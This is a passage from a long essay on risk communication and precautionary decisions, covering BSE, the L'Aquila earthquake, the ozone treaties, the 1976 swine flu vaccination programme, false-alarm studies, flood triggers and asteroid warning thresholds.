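Phillips and his colleagues thought that the government sincerely believed the risk was remote and was preoccupied with preventing an overreaction, so it adopted an approach "whose object was sedation". They did not think ministers had lied, but the public felt betrayed when the announcement came. The Inquiry also found that for years people cited the Southwood report as if it had settled the matter and overlooked its caveat that it might be wrong.

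Van Zwanenberg and Millstone are harsher, arguing that the ministry's main aim was to protect the food industry's profits and the public purse, and that it misrepresented its scientific advice. The exchange of May and June 1990 supports them, since the experts had just told policymakers not to claim certainty. But the two accounts largely agree about how the warning failed. Even an honest belief that beef was safe was enough to weaken the precautions, because it affected how carefully everyone carried them out.

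The Inquiry concluded that advisory committees should explain their reasons in terms a layman can follow, state their assumptions and say where they are uncertain. They should not water down their assessments for fear of alarming the public. Government departments should keep enough in-house expertise to judge whether the advice makes sense. The Inquiry also wanted the advice published, arguing that the public will trust a government only if it is open, including about uncertainty. It warned against playing down a precaution merely because the risk is unproven.

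Few officials seem to have read the Inquiry's 16-volume report. In 2001, after foot-and-mouth disease had struck British farms, Ferguson-Smith complained that the people handling the epidemic had overlooked the report's recommendations. He feared that it would become a "£26m doorstop", according to Just Food, a trade publication.

### L'Aquila, 2009

L'Aquila is a city of about 70,000 people in the mountains of central Italy. Earthquakes devastated it in 1461 and 1703. Small tremors began in the area in the winter of 2008–09, and a local technician named Giampaolo Giuliani claimed he could predict earthquakes by measuring radon gas. In late March, rumours of a coming earthquake frightened people in the nearby town of Sulmona, but none came. On 30 March a tremor of about magnitude 4 shook L'Aquila itself.

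The head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, Guido Bertolaso, sent members of the national commission on major risks to meet there the next day. Police, who were tapping his telephone for another investigation, recorded him describing the meeting as a media operation to reassure the public.

The experts talked for about an hour. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi thought an earthquake like the one in 1703 was unlikely to happen soon, but said that nobody could rule it out. This was a fair summary of the science. But residents remembered a television interview with Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Civil Protection. He said the scientific community had assured him there was no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed when the interviewer suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine. He had recorded the interview before the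 meeting, but many people took it for the experts' conclusion.

His reasoning was wrong as well as badly timed. An increase of one in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so it would take some 2,800 magnitude 4 tremors to release as much as one magnitude 6.3 earthquake. Earthquakes also cluster, so a series of small ones makes a large one somewhat more likely.

The large earthquake struck at 3.32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people. Families in L'Aquila had traditionally left their houses after a strong tremor and spent the night in a square or a car. Tremors had occurred late the previous evening, and some survivors later testified that they and their relatives had stayed indoors because of what the authorities had told them.

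Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six of the experts with manslaughter. They accepted that nobody can predict an earthquake, but argued that the seven had assessed the risk carelessly and given false reassurance, and that certain people had died because they believed it. Many scientists abroad protested that Italy was prosecuting people for failing to predict an earthquake. In October 2012 the judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had asked for.

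In November 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six experts. It held De Bernardinis responsible for the reassurance and cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later. The courts thus distinguished what the scientists had told each other from what the official had told the public. They did not settle whether the experts should have corrected him. None of the experts did so publicly in the six days before the earthquake, although advisers are well placed to notice when an official misstates their findings on television.

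### Publishing small probabilities

Long before the trial, the Civil Protection Department had asked an international commission what science could offer in such a situation. The commission's report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen, Gasparini and colleagues, 2011), found no reliable method for predicting a particular earthquake. But statistical models of clustering can show that the chance of a large earthquake has risen, sometimes to hundreds of times its usual level. The commission recommended that authorities update and publish these probabilities in quiet periods as well as during a crisis, and decide in advance which actions each level of probability would justify.

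A probability can increase greatly and still be small. If a city has a destructive earthquake once every 300 years on average, the chance in any one week is about 0.006 per cent, and a hundredfold increase raises it to only 0.6 per cent. In *Are short-term evacuations warranted?*, Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) applied a cost-benefit analysis to the L'Aquila tremors and concluded that evacuation would rarely be worth its cost. They suggested concentrating on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

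The calculation is different for a family, because a cold night in the car is a minor hardship compared with a death. A chance well below 1 per cent might be enough to justify it, particularly for someone in an old stone house. The people of L'Aquila had their own threshold for leaving their homes, and the official reassurance persuaded some of them to ignore it. If officials had published a figure of 0.6 per cent and said plainly that the risk was higher than usual, they would have left that decision to residents.

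Some seismologists doubt the value of such forecasts. Wang and Rogers (2014) object to them in *Earthquake Preparedness Should Not Fluctuate on a Daily or Weekly Basis*. A strong building protects its occupants all year, including during the many earthquakes that arrive without foreshocks. Wang and Rogers are surely right that most of the money should go to strengthening buildings. But strengthening a medieval city takes decades, and in the meantime people will ask what the latest tremors mean. If scientists have no numerical estimate ready, somebody like Giuliani or De Bernardinis will answer instead.

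### The ozone layer

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, the chemists Molina and Rowland (1974) suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing breaks them down near the ground. They drift upwards for years until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine, which then reacts with ozone:

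Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can destroy thousands more ozone molecules. Chemists could test each reaction in a laboratory, but they could not easily work out the total effect, because it depended on dozens of other reactions and on how air moves through the stratosphere.

The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the question repeatedly. Its committees estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed constant.

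| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7%, with a range of 2–20% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

Most of these changes came from laboratory work. In 1977, for example, researchers found that one reaction involving nitric oxide was far faster than they had thought, which more than doubled the predicted loss. Later measurements lowered the prediction again. Someone who followed the estimates from 1979 to 1984 could reasonably have concluded that the problem was going away.

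The 1976 committee thought some regulation would almost certainly be necessary, but it advised waiting up to two years for better measurements. The United States did roughly that, and in 1978 it banned CFCs from most spray cans. Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted them, while most of Europe did much less.

### What was still unproven when governments signed

Governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, before anyone had reliably measured any loss of ozone due to CFCs. The case rested on laboratory chemistry and computer models, and the latest academy estimate was the lowest yet. The treaty was correspondingly modest. Its members promised to cooperate on research and monitoring and set up a procedure for agreeing on controls later, but they did not have to cut CFCs. The United States and its allies had wanted a ban on spray cans, the European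 Community had preferred a cap on production, and neither would accept the other's proposal.

Two months later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. No model had predicted such a loss. The models left out reactions that occur on ice clouds in the extreme cold of the polar winter and help turn chlorine into a form that destroys ozone. This omission resembled the missing branch in the volcanologists' event tree. The academy's committees had argued for years about the rates of known reactions, but reactions they had not included caused the worst damage.

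In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Scientists had established that the ozone hole existed but still disagreed about its cause. Some blamed chlorine, some thought winds were bringing up air with little ozone, and others suspected the solar cycle. A research aircraft was flying through the hole that month to test these explanations. It found that ozone fell sharply just where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations above, was abundant. The team announced its first results two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the northern mid-latitudes.

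The negotiators therefore acted on a plausible mechanism, a wide range of estimates and an alarming observation that nobody had yet explained. The cut they agreed to, halving CFC use, was too small, because chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising for decades. But the Protocol required regular scientific reviews and let its members tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

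Some CFCs stay in the air for about a century, so acting too late would be harder to undo than acting too early, as in Pindyck's example of the long-lived pollutant.

### Why it was easier to act on ozone

Cutting CFCs was cheap compared with the harm they might do. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Cass Sunstein, a critic of the strong precautionary principle, reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency put the Montreal Protocol's cost to the United States at $21 billion and its benefits at $3,575 billion, mostly from preventing cancers up to the year 2165. On those figures, the Protocol was worth signing for anyone who saw more than about a 0.6 per cent chance that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer. An estimate of benefits over 180 years is unreliable, but even if it was ten times too high, the threshold would rise only to about 6 per cent.

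Substitutes kept the cost down. Makers of spray cans could switch to cheap hydrocarbons or to pumps, and many American companies had done so before the 1978 ban took effect. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had looked for alternatives in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if the market would pay for them. The Protocol's limits created that market, so governments didn't need to wait for substitutes before setting limits.

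Industry had resisted for a decade, but in 1986 an alliance of American producers and users supported an international limit on the growth of CFCs. American companies had already lost most of the spray-can market and feared that Congress would impose further rules on them alone. A treaty would bind their European competitors too. DuPont could also expect to profit from selling the replacements. It still opposed a complete phase-out until March 1988, when it changed its position within days of the international panel's report.

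Only a couple of dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could check compliance without inspecting every refrigerator. With BSE, by contrast, the Ministry of Agriculture depended on hundreds of slaughterhouses, and it was also trying to reassure the beef industry's customers.

### The limits of three cases

People remember these cases because of how they ended. Suppose advisers describe 50 independent dangers as remote and are right to put each at 2 per cent. The chance that at least one will happen is about 64 per cent. A historian who studies only a danger that happened will find a reassuring report, a caveat that officials neglected and perhaps a junior adviser who urged them to prepare. The files on the dangers that never happened may contain the same things, but nobody will hold an inquiry into them. Variant CJD and the earthquake of 6 April did happen, but that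 does not prove that "remote" was a poor estimate in 1989 or that the chance of an earthquake was high on 31 March.

The ozone treaties benefit from the same kind of hindsight. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston warned that exhaust from a planned fleet of supersonic airliners could destroy much of the ozone layer. By the end of the decade, the same revisions to reaction rates that had raised the estimated ozone loss from CFCs had reduced the estimate for the airliners to almost nothing. Airlines bought very few of the planes, mainly for reasons other than ozone, and Johnston's warning is now largely forgotten. If the reaction rates had turned out differently, people might now credit him with saving the ozone layer and regard the ban on CFCs in spray cans as a costly overreaction.

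Three cases also can't show how often early action is worthwhile. That would require a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. The list would have to include warnings that led governments to act against threats that never materialised, such as the one behind the American swine flu programme of 1976.

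## What happens to trust when the predicted event does not come?

In 1976 the United States set out to vaccinate its whole population against a flu pandemic that never came. The programme reached more than 40 million people in eleven weeks before a rare side effect stopped it, and people have cited it as a false alarm ever since. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the decisions from files and interviews. The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked for the study because he wanted to know how to deal with experts the next time.

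### Fort Dix and the meeting of 10 March

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill with coughs and fever. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the CDC's laboratory reported that he and three others had swine flu, which since the 1920s had seldom infected people who had no contact with pigs. Only 13 men were known to have fallen ill from it, but blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught it, so the virus was clearly passing from person to person.

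The virus was related to the one that killed about half a million Americans in 1918, and hardly anybody under 50 had antibodies to it. Many experts also believed that a new strain always caused a pandemic and that pandemics came about every 11 years. They had little evidence for this. In *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, Dowdle (2006) found gaps of 28, 39 and 11 years between the recognised pandemics since 1890.

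By March nobody had found another case anywhere in the world. At Fort Dix, the ordinary winter strain, called Victoria, had displaced the new one.

ACIP, the vaccine committee, met on 10 March, chaired by the CDC's director, David Sencer. Most members put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, as they later told Neustadt and Fineberg, but none said so in the meeting. Russell Alexander, a public health professor from Seattle, mildly asked at what point the government would stop preparing to inject everybody and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. The committee agreed that manufacturers should make the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it. It never decided whether to carry out the plan if no more cases appeared.

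### The memorandum

Within three days Sencer had written a nine-page memorandum that settled the question. He presented the situation as "go or no go" and asked for about $134 million to make the vaccine, plan the campaign, inject everyone and watch for the disease.

Part of this was urgent. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in fertilised eggs, and they had just finished the year's supply. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) explains that if they slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not start again for several months. (Donald Millar ran the programme at the CDC.) This set a deadline for ordering eggs, but the first injections were months away. Sencer combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it because he thought a stockpile would be useless, since air travellers could spread the flu across the country in weeks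 and a vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune.

When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked how likely a pandemic was, an official told him "unknown". Mathews took this to mean more than zero, which he thought was enough reason to act, because no politician could later tell voters that he had known of the risk and done nothing. The same morning he wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". In five days, privately estimated odds of 2 to 20 per cent had become a "strong possibility" in Sencer's memorandum and a certainty in Mathews's note.

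Mathews had also merged two uncertainties, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that somebody who gives each a 2 per cent chance should put the probability of another 1918 at 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. President Gerald Ford never heard a calculation like this. His assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper, declined to give him a probability, though he once offered "one to 99".

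Ford did try to find out whether the experts disagreed. On 24 March he gathered a group of them at the White House and asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He then asked for objections and offered to hear doubts in private. One person who attended later regretted keeping quiet. Alexander was not there because nobody had proposed inviting him. Ford went straight from the meeting to the press room and announced a vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

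### From the first injection to the suspension

In June, trials showed that a single dose worked poorly in children, and there was not enough vaccine to give them two. Then insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not bottle any vaccine without protection against lawsuits. Congress gave them that protection in August, after a mysterious illness among war veterans in Philadelphia had briefly looked like swine flu. Injections began on 1 October instead of in July.

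Ten days later, three people over 70 died in Pittsburgh soon after receiving the vaccine at the same clinic. Nine states suspended their programmes. Millar then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. If a million of them had a flu shot, more than a hundred would die within a day even if the shots contained only water. CDC staff had discussed such coincidental deaths beforehand but had not warned the public, partly for fear of putting people off.

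In late November, doctors in Minnesota began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, in people who had received the vaccine. The CDC's unusually thorough system for detecting side effects soon showed that vaccinated people were developing the syndrome about 11 times as often as others. The risk was still small, about 1 in 105,000, with a risk of death of about 1 in 2 million. Almost anybody would have accepted it in a pandemic, but no pandemic had arrived, and officials could not honestly write a consent form until they knew the size of the risk. They suspended the programme on 16 December. By then doctors had reported 532 cases and 32 deaths, according to *Lessons Learned from 1976 Swine Influenza Program*, a draft annex to a later US pandemic plan.

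Califano replaced Sencer two months later. The CDC had been one of the few federal agencies that reporters still trusted after Watergate and Vietnam, and a television science correspondent told Neustadt and Fineberg that it had "lost its innocence". They found little sign of a lasting effect on the general public, though they admitted nobody had good information about it. They could document damage only among doctors, journalists and members of Congress, whose support the CDC would need for its next warning.

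### Why the WHO chose to wait

The World Health Organization (WHO) convened its own flu experts in Geneva on 7 and 8 April. They advised countries to keep watching for cases, and advised those that could make a vaccine to stockpile it. Their advice was close to what Alexander wanted, and it turned out to be right.

For *WHO Knows Best?*, Dehner (2010) read the drafts and interviewed some of those involved, and he doubts that better science explains the choice. Few countries apart from the United States could have vaccinated most of their people. Britain's main manufacturer made about a million doses a year and might have managed three million in an emergency. D. A. Henderson, who then led the WHO's smallpox campaign and had met the European manufacturers, later wrote of the recommendation, "I know the decision to have been borne of necessity."

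The experts also made the outbreak sound milder as they redrafted. They highlighted a British experiment in which six volunteers caught the virus and none became seriously ill, although the researchers had used a strain weakened by repeated growth in eggs. In the press release, the description of the virus's spread changed from "person-to-person" to "among humans".

Dowdle, who ran the CDC's virology division and helped write the recommendation, remembers it differently. He told Dehner that by April even poor surveillance should have picked up something if the virus was spreading. Both accounts can be true, because the lack of detected spread since February was real evidence and the experts also had a reason to give it as much weight as they could.

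### Separating the decisions

In *Reflections*, their closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg accept that the government should have started making vaccine in March. They object that it decided everything else at the same time, and they would have given each decision its own deadline.

| Decision | Latest sensible date | What could still be learned first |
|---|---|---|
| Order eggs and make vaccine | Late March | Almost nothing |
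| Plan how to deliver it | Spring | How many doses children need |
| Begin injections | When the vaccine is ready | Whether the virus has appeared anywhere else |
| Continue injections | Every week | Side effects, and whether there is any disease |

They also wanted officials to write down their assumptions before deciding and to publish them. Sencer's plan assumed, among other things, that each egg would yield plenty of vaccine, that one dose would protect anyone, that Congress would not need to pass a law on liability and that nearly everyone would want the injection. All of these assumptions proved wrong. With a written list, someone could have noticed in June that several had already failed and asked whether the plan still made sense.

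Neustadt and Fineberg also wanted the experts to state probabilities, but doubted that doctors of that generation would agree. A health secretary could instead ask Alexander's question: what evidence would make us change course, and to what? For swine flu, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that mass vaccination could have waited for a second outbreak of a stated size, a trigger that everyone could understand. Without such a trigger, Ford had no occasion to reconsider. Nothing that happened between March and December could count against the programme as long as Cooper told him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown.

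### Is this hindsight?

The critics could be giving Alexander credit for a lucky guess. Even the private odds of 2 to 20 per cent come from interviews held after the pandemic failed to arrive, when people may have remembered being more doubtful than they had been.

But much of the criticism dates from 1976. Alexander wrote to Sencer in April, urging him not to begin injections unless there was another outbreak. In June, Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine and had stood beside Ford at the announcement, argued for a stockpile. Fifteen experts in a Delphi exercise that year put the chance of further outbreaks at 10 per cent. Dowdle dates the exercise to April and May, while Sencer and Millar place it in early autumn, but both dates are before anyone knew how the winter would turn out.

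Not every critic of mass vaccination had good reasons. Martin Goldfield, New Jersey's chief epidemiologist, opposed it from the start, but he predicted that about 15 per cent of the population would suffer a disabling reaction, and the actual share was far smaller.

The best argument for Sencer is that a stockpile might have failed. Dehner notes that in 1957 and 1968 the flu peaked less than six months after its discovery, before any country had vaccinated enough people to matter. The CDC told ACIP that mass vaccination would take two to three months even if everything went smoothly, while a pandemic strain could be widespread in less than two. The actual campaign was slower. It vaccinated 6.4 million people in the second week of November, and at that pace it would have needed about 31 weeks to reach 200 million. Some sceptical state officials claimed that they could have finished in six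 weeks or two months once people were frightened. Nobody can check this, though people do consent to vaccination more quickly when they are afraid.

Some invented figures show how much depended on speed. Suppose a pandemic would kill 30,000 Americans and vaccinating 200 million people beforehand would save half of them. At one death per 2 million injections, the vaccine itself would kill about 100. If the chance of a pandemic is 10 per cent, vaccinating at once saves 1,500 − 100 = 1,400 lives on average. A government that waits for a second outbreak would save only a share *s* of the 15,000, but would usually avoid the side effects. Its average is

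0.1 × (15,000*s* − 100) = 1,500*s* − 10.

This is more than 1,400 only if *s* is above 94 per cent, which no health department could have promised. At a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic, waiting is better if *s* is above about 67 per cent.

The chance was also falling. If a true pandemic strain would have turned up somewhere else by June four times out of five, four months without a case would reduce a 10 per cent chance to

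(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2 per cent.

On these figures, a reasonable person could have favoured immediate vaccination in March and a stockpile in June. The calculation leaves out money and the CDC's reputation, both of which favour waiting. Nobody in March knew how dangerous the vaccine was, but the CDC official in charge of surveillance expected some neurological side effects, and Guillain-Barré was on his list. Officials could have replaced the 100 deaths with a guess and seen how the result changed.

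Sencer and Millar still defend acting early. They write that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact, and that the $137 million cost was trivial compared with that of a pandemic. Yet they also call the decision to begin injections "worthy of serious question and debate". The failure to review the plan in the summer is much harder to defend than the alarm in March, and one can criticise it without knowing how the year ended.

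### The 2009 pandemic

In April 2009 another flu virus of swine origin appeared in Mexico and the United States. This one spread, and the WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. Most people who caught it recovered easily, and by the following winter governments were trying to cancel vaccine orders. France had ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated about 8 per cent of its population.

Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor who chaired the health committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, called the 2009 swine flu outbreak a false pandemic and accused drug companies of influencing the WHO. Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (2010) that several scientists who had helped write the WHO's pandemic guidance had done paid work for companies that stood to profit from it. Critics also noticed that the WHO had removed a phrase about "enormous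 numbers of deaths and illness" from a web page describing pandemics a few weeks before it declared the pandemic.

To review its conduct, the WHO appointed an outside committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who co-wrote *The Swine Flu Affair*. In its 2011 report, the committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions, but it found that the WHO had given people good reasons for suspicion. The WHO had kept the names of its emergency advisers secret, had described pandemics inconsistently and had no clear measure of how severe this one was. Its alert phases tracked how far a virus had spread, so a mild virus could reach the highest phase. The committee also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

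The 2009 flu pandemic did happen, so the warning was not a false alarm. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, but most people who die of flu are never tested. Dawood and colleagues (2012) estimated about 284,000 deaths in the first year (range about 152,000 to 575,000), mostly among people under 65. People complained that the danger had been exaggerated largely because they compared the outcome with worst cases. British planners had published a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths, and Deirdre Hine counted 457 in her official review (2010). A worst case should be far higher than the usual result, but someone who reads it as a forecast will conclude that the experts were wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

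### Do people stop listening?

Pandemics are too rare to show how false alarms affect the public's response. Tornado warnings are much more useful, because American forecasters issue thousands a year and about three quarters are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for the storm's strength and other differences, it found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between places, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. This result is especially worrying because it concerns actual casualties. But places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the study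 could not measure, and it had no direct evidence of what people did when warned.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, used a large regional survey to examine whether false alarms affect how people respond to tornado warnings by reducing trust. People who thought their local warnings were often wrong trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say that they would take shelter. Missed tornadoes also reduced trust. The researchers matched the answers to weather records and found that people's impressions partly reflected the warnings they had received. However, what people say they would do is a weak guide to what they do when a warning comes.

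LeClerc and Joslyn controlled the number of false alarms in their later road-salting experiment, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants whose computer advice included more false alarms followed it less and made worse decisions. The effect was modest, though, and a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference.

Other studies find that false alarms have little or no effect. For *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) interviewed people on the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. Officials had ordered evacuations for the first, which missed much of the area, but few residents cited that as a reason for staying during the second. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people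 said they would protect themselves. People who believed there were more false alarms were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed about 800 people and did find that those in counties with more false alarms took less protective action, but residents' beliefs about how common false alarms were had no relation to the actual figure.

Taken together, these studies suggest that frequent false alarms probably weaken the response somewhat, and that one or two do not destroy it. An adviser can allow for this in the cost-loss rule. Suppose that a false alarm costs *k* in lost trust and a missed event costs *m*, on top of the protection *C* and the loss *L*. Warning is then worthwhile when

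*p* > (*C* + *k*) / (*L* + *k* + *m*).

If protection costs 100 and the loss is 1,000, the threshold without *k* and *m* is 10 per cent. If the trust lost through a false alarm (*k*) is valued at 20, the threshold rises to about 12 per cent. If the trust lost through a missed event (*m*) is also included, at 200, the threshold falls to just under 10 per cent. Advisers who keep quiet to protect their reputation usually consider the trust they would lose through a false alarm but overlook what they would lose through a missed event.

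The tornado results may not carry over to a national vaccination campaign. People in Oklahoma hear many tornado warnings, and a false one means half an hour in the basement for them. In 1976 the president gave Americans a single warning, and some of those who were vaccinated in response were paralysed. Harm from a precaution may well damage trust more than a false alarm does, but none of these studies tested that.

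### Counting regulatory false alarms

Governments also worry about regulating a product that later proves harmless. In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined how often this happens. They drew on an earlier study by Hansen and others, who searched the literature for cases that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm. The search found 88 cases, and the researchers checked each one against current evidence.

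Hansen and his colleagues concluded that only four of the alleged false alarms they reviewed were in fact false: the swine flu programme, limits on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the American response to a fungus that attacked maize in 1970. In some of the other cases the danger was real, and in others the science was still unsettled. Some alarms had never led to regulation. In the remaining cases the critics had defined the risk too narrowly, or their real complaint was that the regulation had created a different risk. Hansen and his colleagues therefore argued that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to reject precaution.

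In *Regulatory False Positives: True, False, or Uncertain?* (2007), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that the tests used to identify false alarms made them almost impossible to find. Some risks had been counted as real because no safe level of exposure was known, because regulators had made deliberately cautious assumptions, or because a study had reported a correlation. A harmless substance could meet any of those tests, which Cox thought might explain why so few false alarms were found.

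His criticism is strong, and the choice of cases creates a further problem. All 88 are cases that somebody complained about in print, so they exclude needless rules that nobody attacked. Four out of 88 is therefore not the rate at which precautions turn out to be needless. The review does show that critics often declare a false alarm too early, but that is a more limited finding than the review's own conclusion.

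### When the precaution works

A successful precaution can look exactly like a false alarm. Suppose engineers give an old dam a 50 per cent chance of failing in the next flood, and the town pays for repairs that would prevent nine failures out of ten. The flood comes and the dam holds. The chance that it would have failed without the repairs is now

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47 per cent.

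If a town repairs its dam on engineers' advice and the dam holds, the town has learned almost nothing about whether it needed the repairs. A taxpayer who remembers only the bill and the intact dam will think the engineers exaggerated.

Voters do seem to overlook this kind of protection. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although the researchers estimated that a dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

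Investigators can sometimes tell a false alarm from a disaster that was prevented by looking at places that had no protection. Swine flu was a false alarm by this test. The virus had vanished months before the first injection, most Americans were never vaccinated, and the countries that vaccinated nobody had no pandemic either. The year 2000 computer bug is harder to judge. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending on repairs was unnecessary, since countries and small firms that did little had few failures. But many of them used software that somebody else had already fixed, which gave them some protection.

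Before anyone acts, advisers can make the later judgment easier by writing down what they would expect to see if the danger is real and the precaution works, and what they would expect to see if there was never any danger. For the dam, they might ask the repair crew to photograph the foundations before pouring the concrete.

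## What should governments prepare, and what should trigger action?

A trigger, such as the second swine flu outbreak that Neustadt and Fineberg would have waited for in 1976, is only one part of a contingency plan. The other parts determine whether anyone acts once someone observes the trigger.

### The parts of a plan

The United Nations releases some humanitarian aid when forecasters predict a disaster, a practice it calls anticipatory action. LEAP's *AI for Early Warning Systems and Anticipatory Action*, from an American climate research centre, lists what the UN requires in advance: a trigger, a set of activities and a source of money. A government also needs to name the person who decides and settle when the emergency measures will end.

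| Part | In the river town | The risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The upstream gauge reaches four metres | Officials argue about whether it is time |
| Action | Move the hospital's patients to the next town | Officials improvise during the flood |
| Money | A reserve the mayor can spend at once | The ambulance company waits for a council vote |
| Decider | The mayor, or his deputy if nobody can reach him in 15 minutes | Each official waits for another |
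| Standing down | The gauge stays below three metres for a day | Nobody dares to send the patients home |

The mark for standing down is lower than the trigger because if both were four metres, ambulances would carry frail patients back and forth whenever the river hovered around that level.

An advisory body can propose all five parts, but only the government can commit the money and give someone the authority to decide. That person can always ask for one more reading, which would bring back some of the delay that a trigger should remove. One compromise is to make the action automatic unless that person cancels it and records why.

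### A trigger that is too low or too high

Suppose the town faces 1,000 spells of heavy rain, and 50 of them end in a flood. As before, a flood costs 1,000, protection costs 100 and being prepared costs 10 each time. The hydrologist compares three possible triggers, using invented figures.

| Gauge level | Floods caught in time | Missed events | False alarms | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
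| 3 metres | 48 | 2 | 300 | 46.8 |
| 4 metres | 40 | 10 | 95 | 33.5 |
| 5 metres | 15 | 35 | 10 | 47.5 |

Doing nothing would cost 50 on average, so a badly chosen trigger wastes nearly all the benefit of having a plan. If the trigger is set at three metres, the town pays for hundreds of needless evacuations. If it is set at five metres, the town seldom evacuates needlessly, but the water usually arrives before the ambulances have finished.

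The hydrologist can choose a trigger level by comparing what each reduction would save with what it would cost. Lowering the trigger from five metres to four catches 25 more floods, which saves 25,000, and requires 110 more evacuations, which cost 11,000. Lowering it to three metres saves only 8,000 more and costs another 21,300. Four metres is therefore the best of the three levels for moving patients. Telephoning the ambulance drivers costs almost nothing, so the town could do that at three metres. A good plan will often have several triggers, with the cheapest actions first.

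### Asteroids

Astronomers and space agencies have written down triggers of this kind. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) collects observations and issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), whose members are mostly space agencies, considers how to deflect an asteroid. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* sets out three thresholds that the two groups agreed on in 2017.

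| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 m | Any |
| Governments start preparing on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 m | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning possible missions | Above 1% | Above 50 m | Within 50 years |

SMPAG describes the 1 per cent threshold as a compromise between alarming people too readily and warning them too late, and chose a figure the public could understand. Mission planning begins at a lower probability than planning on the ground, which makes sense because a spacecraft takes years to build and reach its target, while a city can plan an evacuation much faster.

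The first real test was 2024 YR4, an asteroid that a telescope in Chile detected on 27 December 2024. Astronomers estimated its size at 40 to 90 metres. On 29 January 2025, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of an impact at 1.3 per cent, somewhere along a path from the eastern Pacific across South America, the Atlantic and Africa towards Asia. The next day, the UN's space office passed the warning to all 193 member states, the first time it had sent one.

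The estimate then rose to 3.1 per cent on 18 February. It had fallen below 1 per cent by 21 February and to 0.004 per cent two days later, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), which gave the all-clear.

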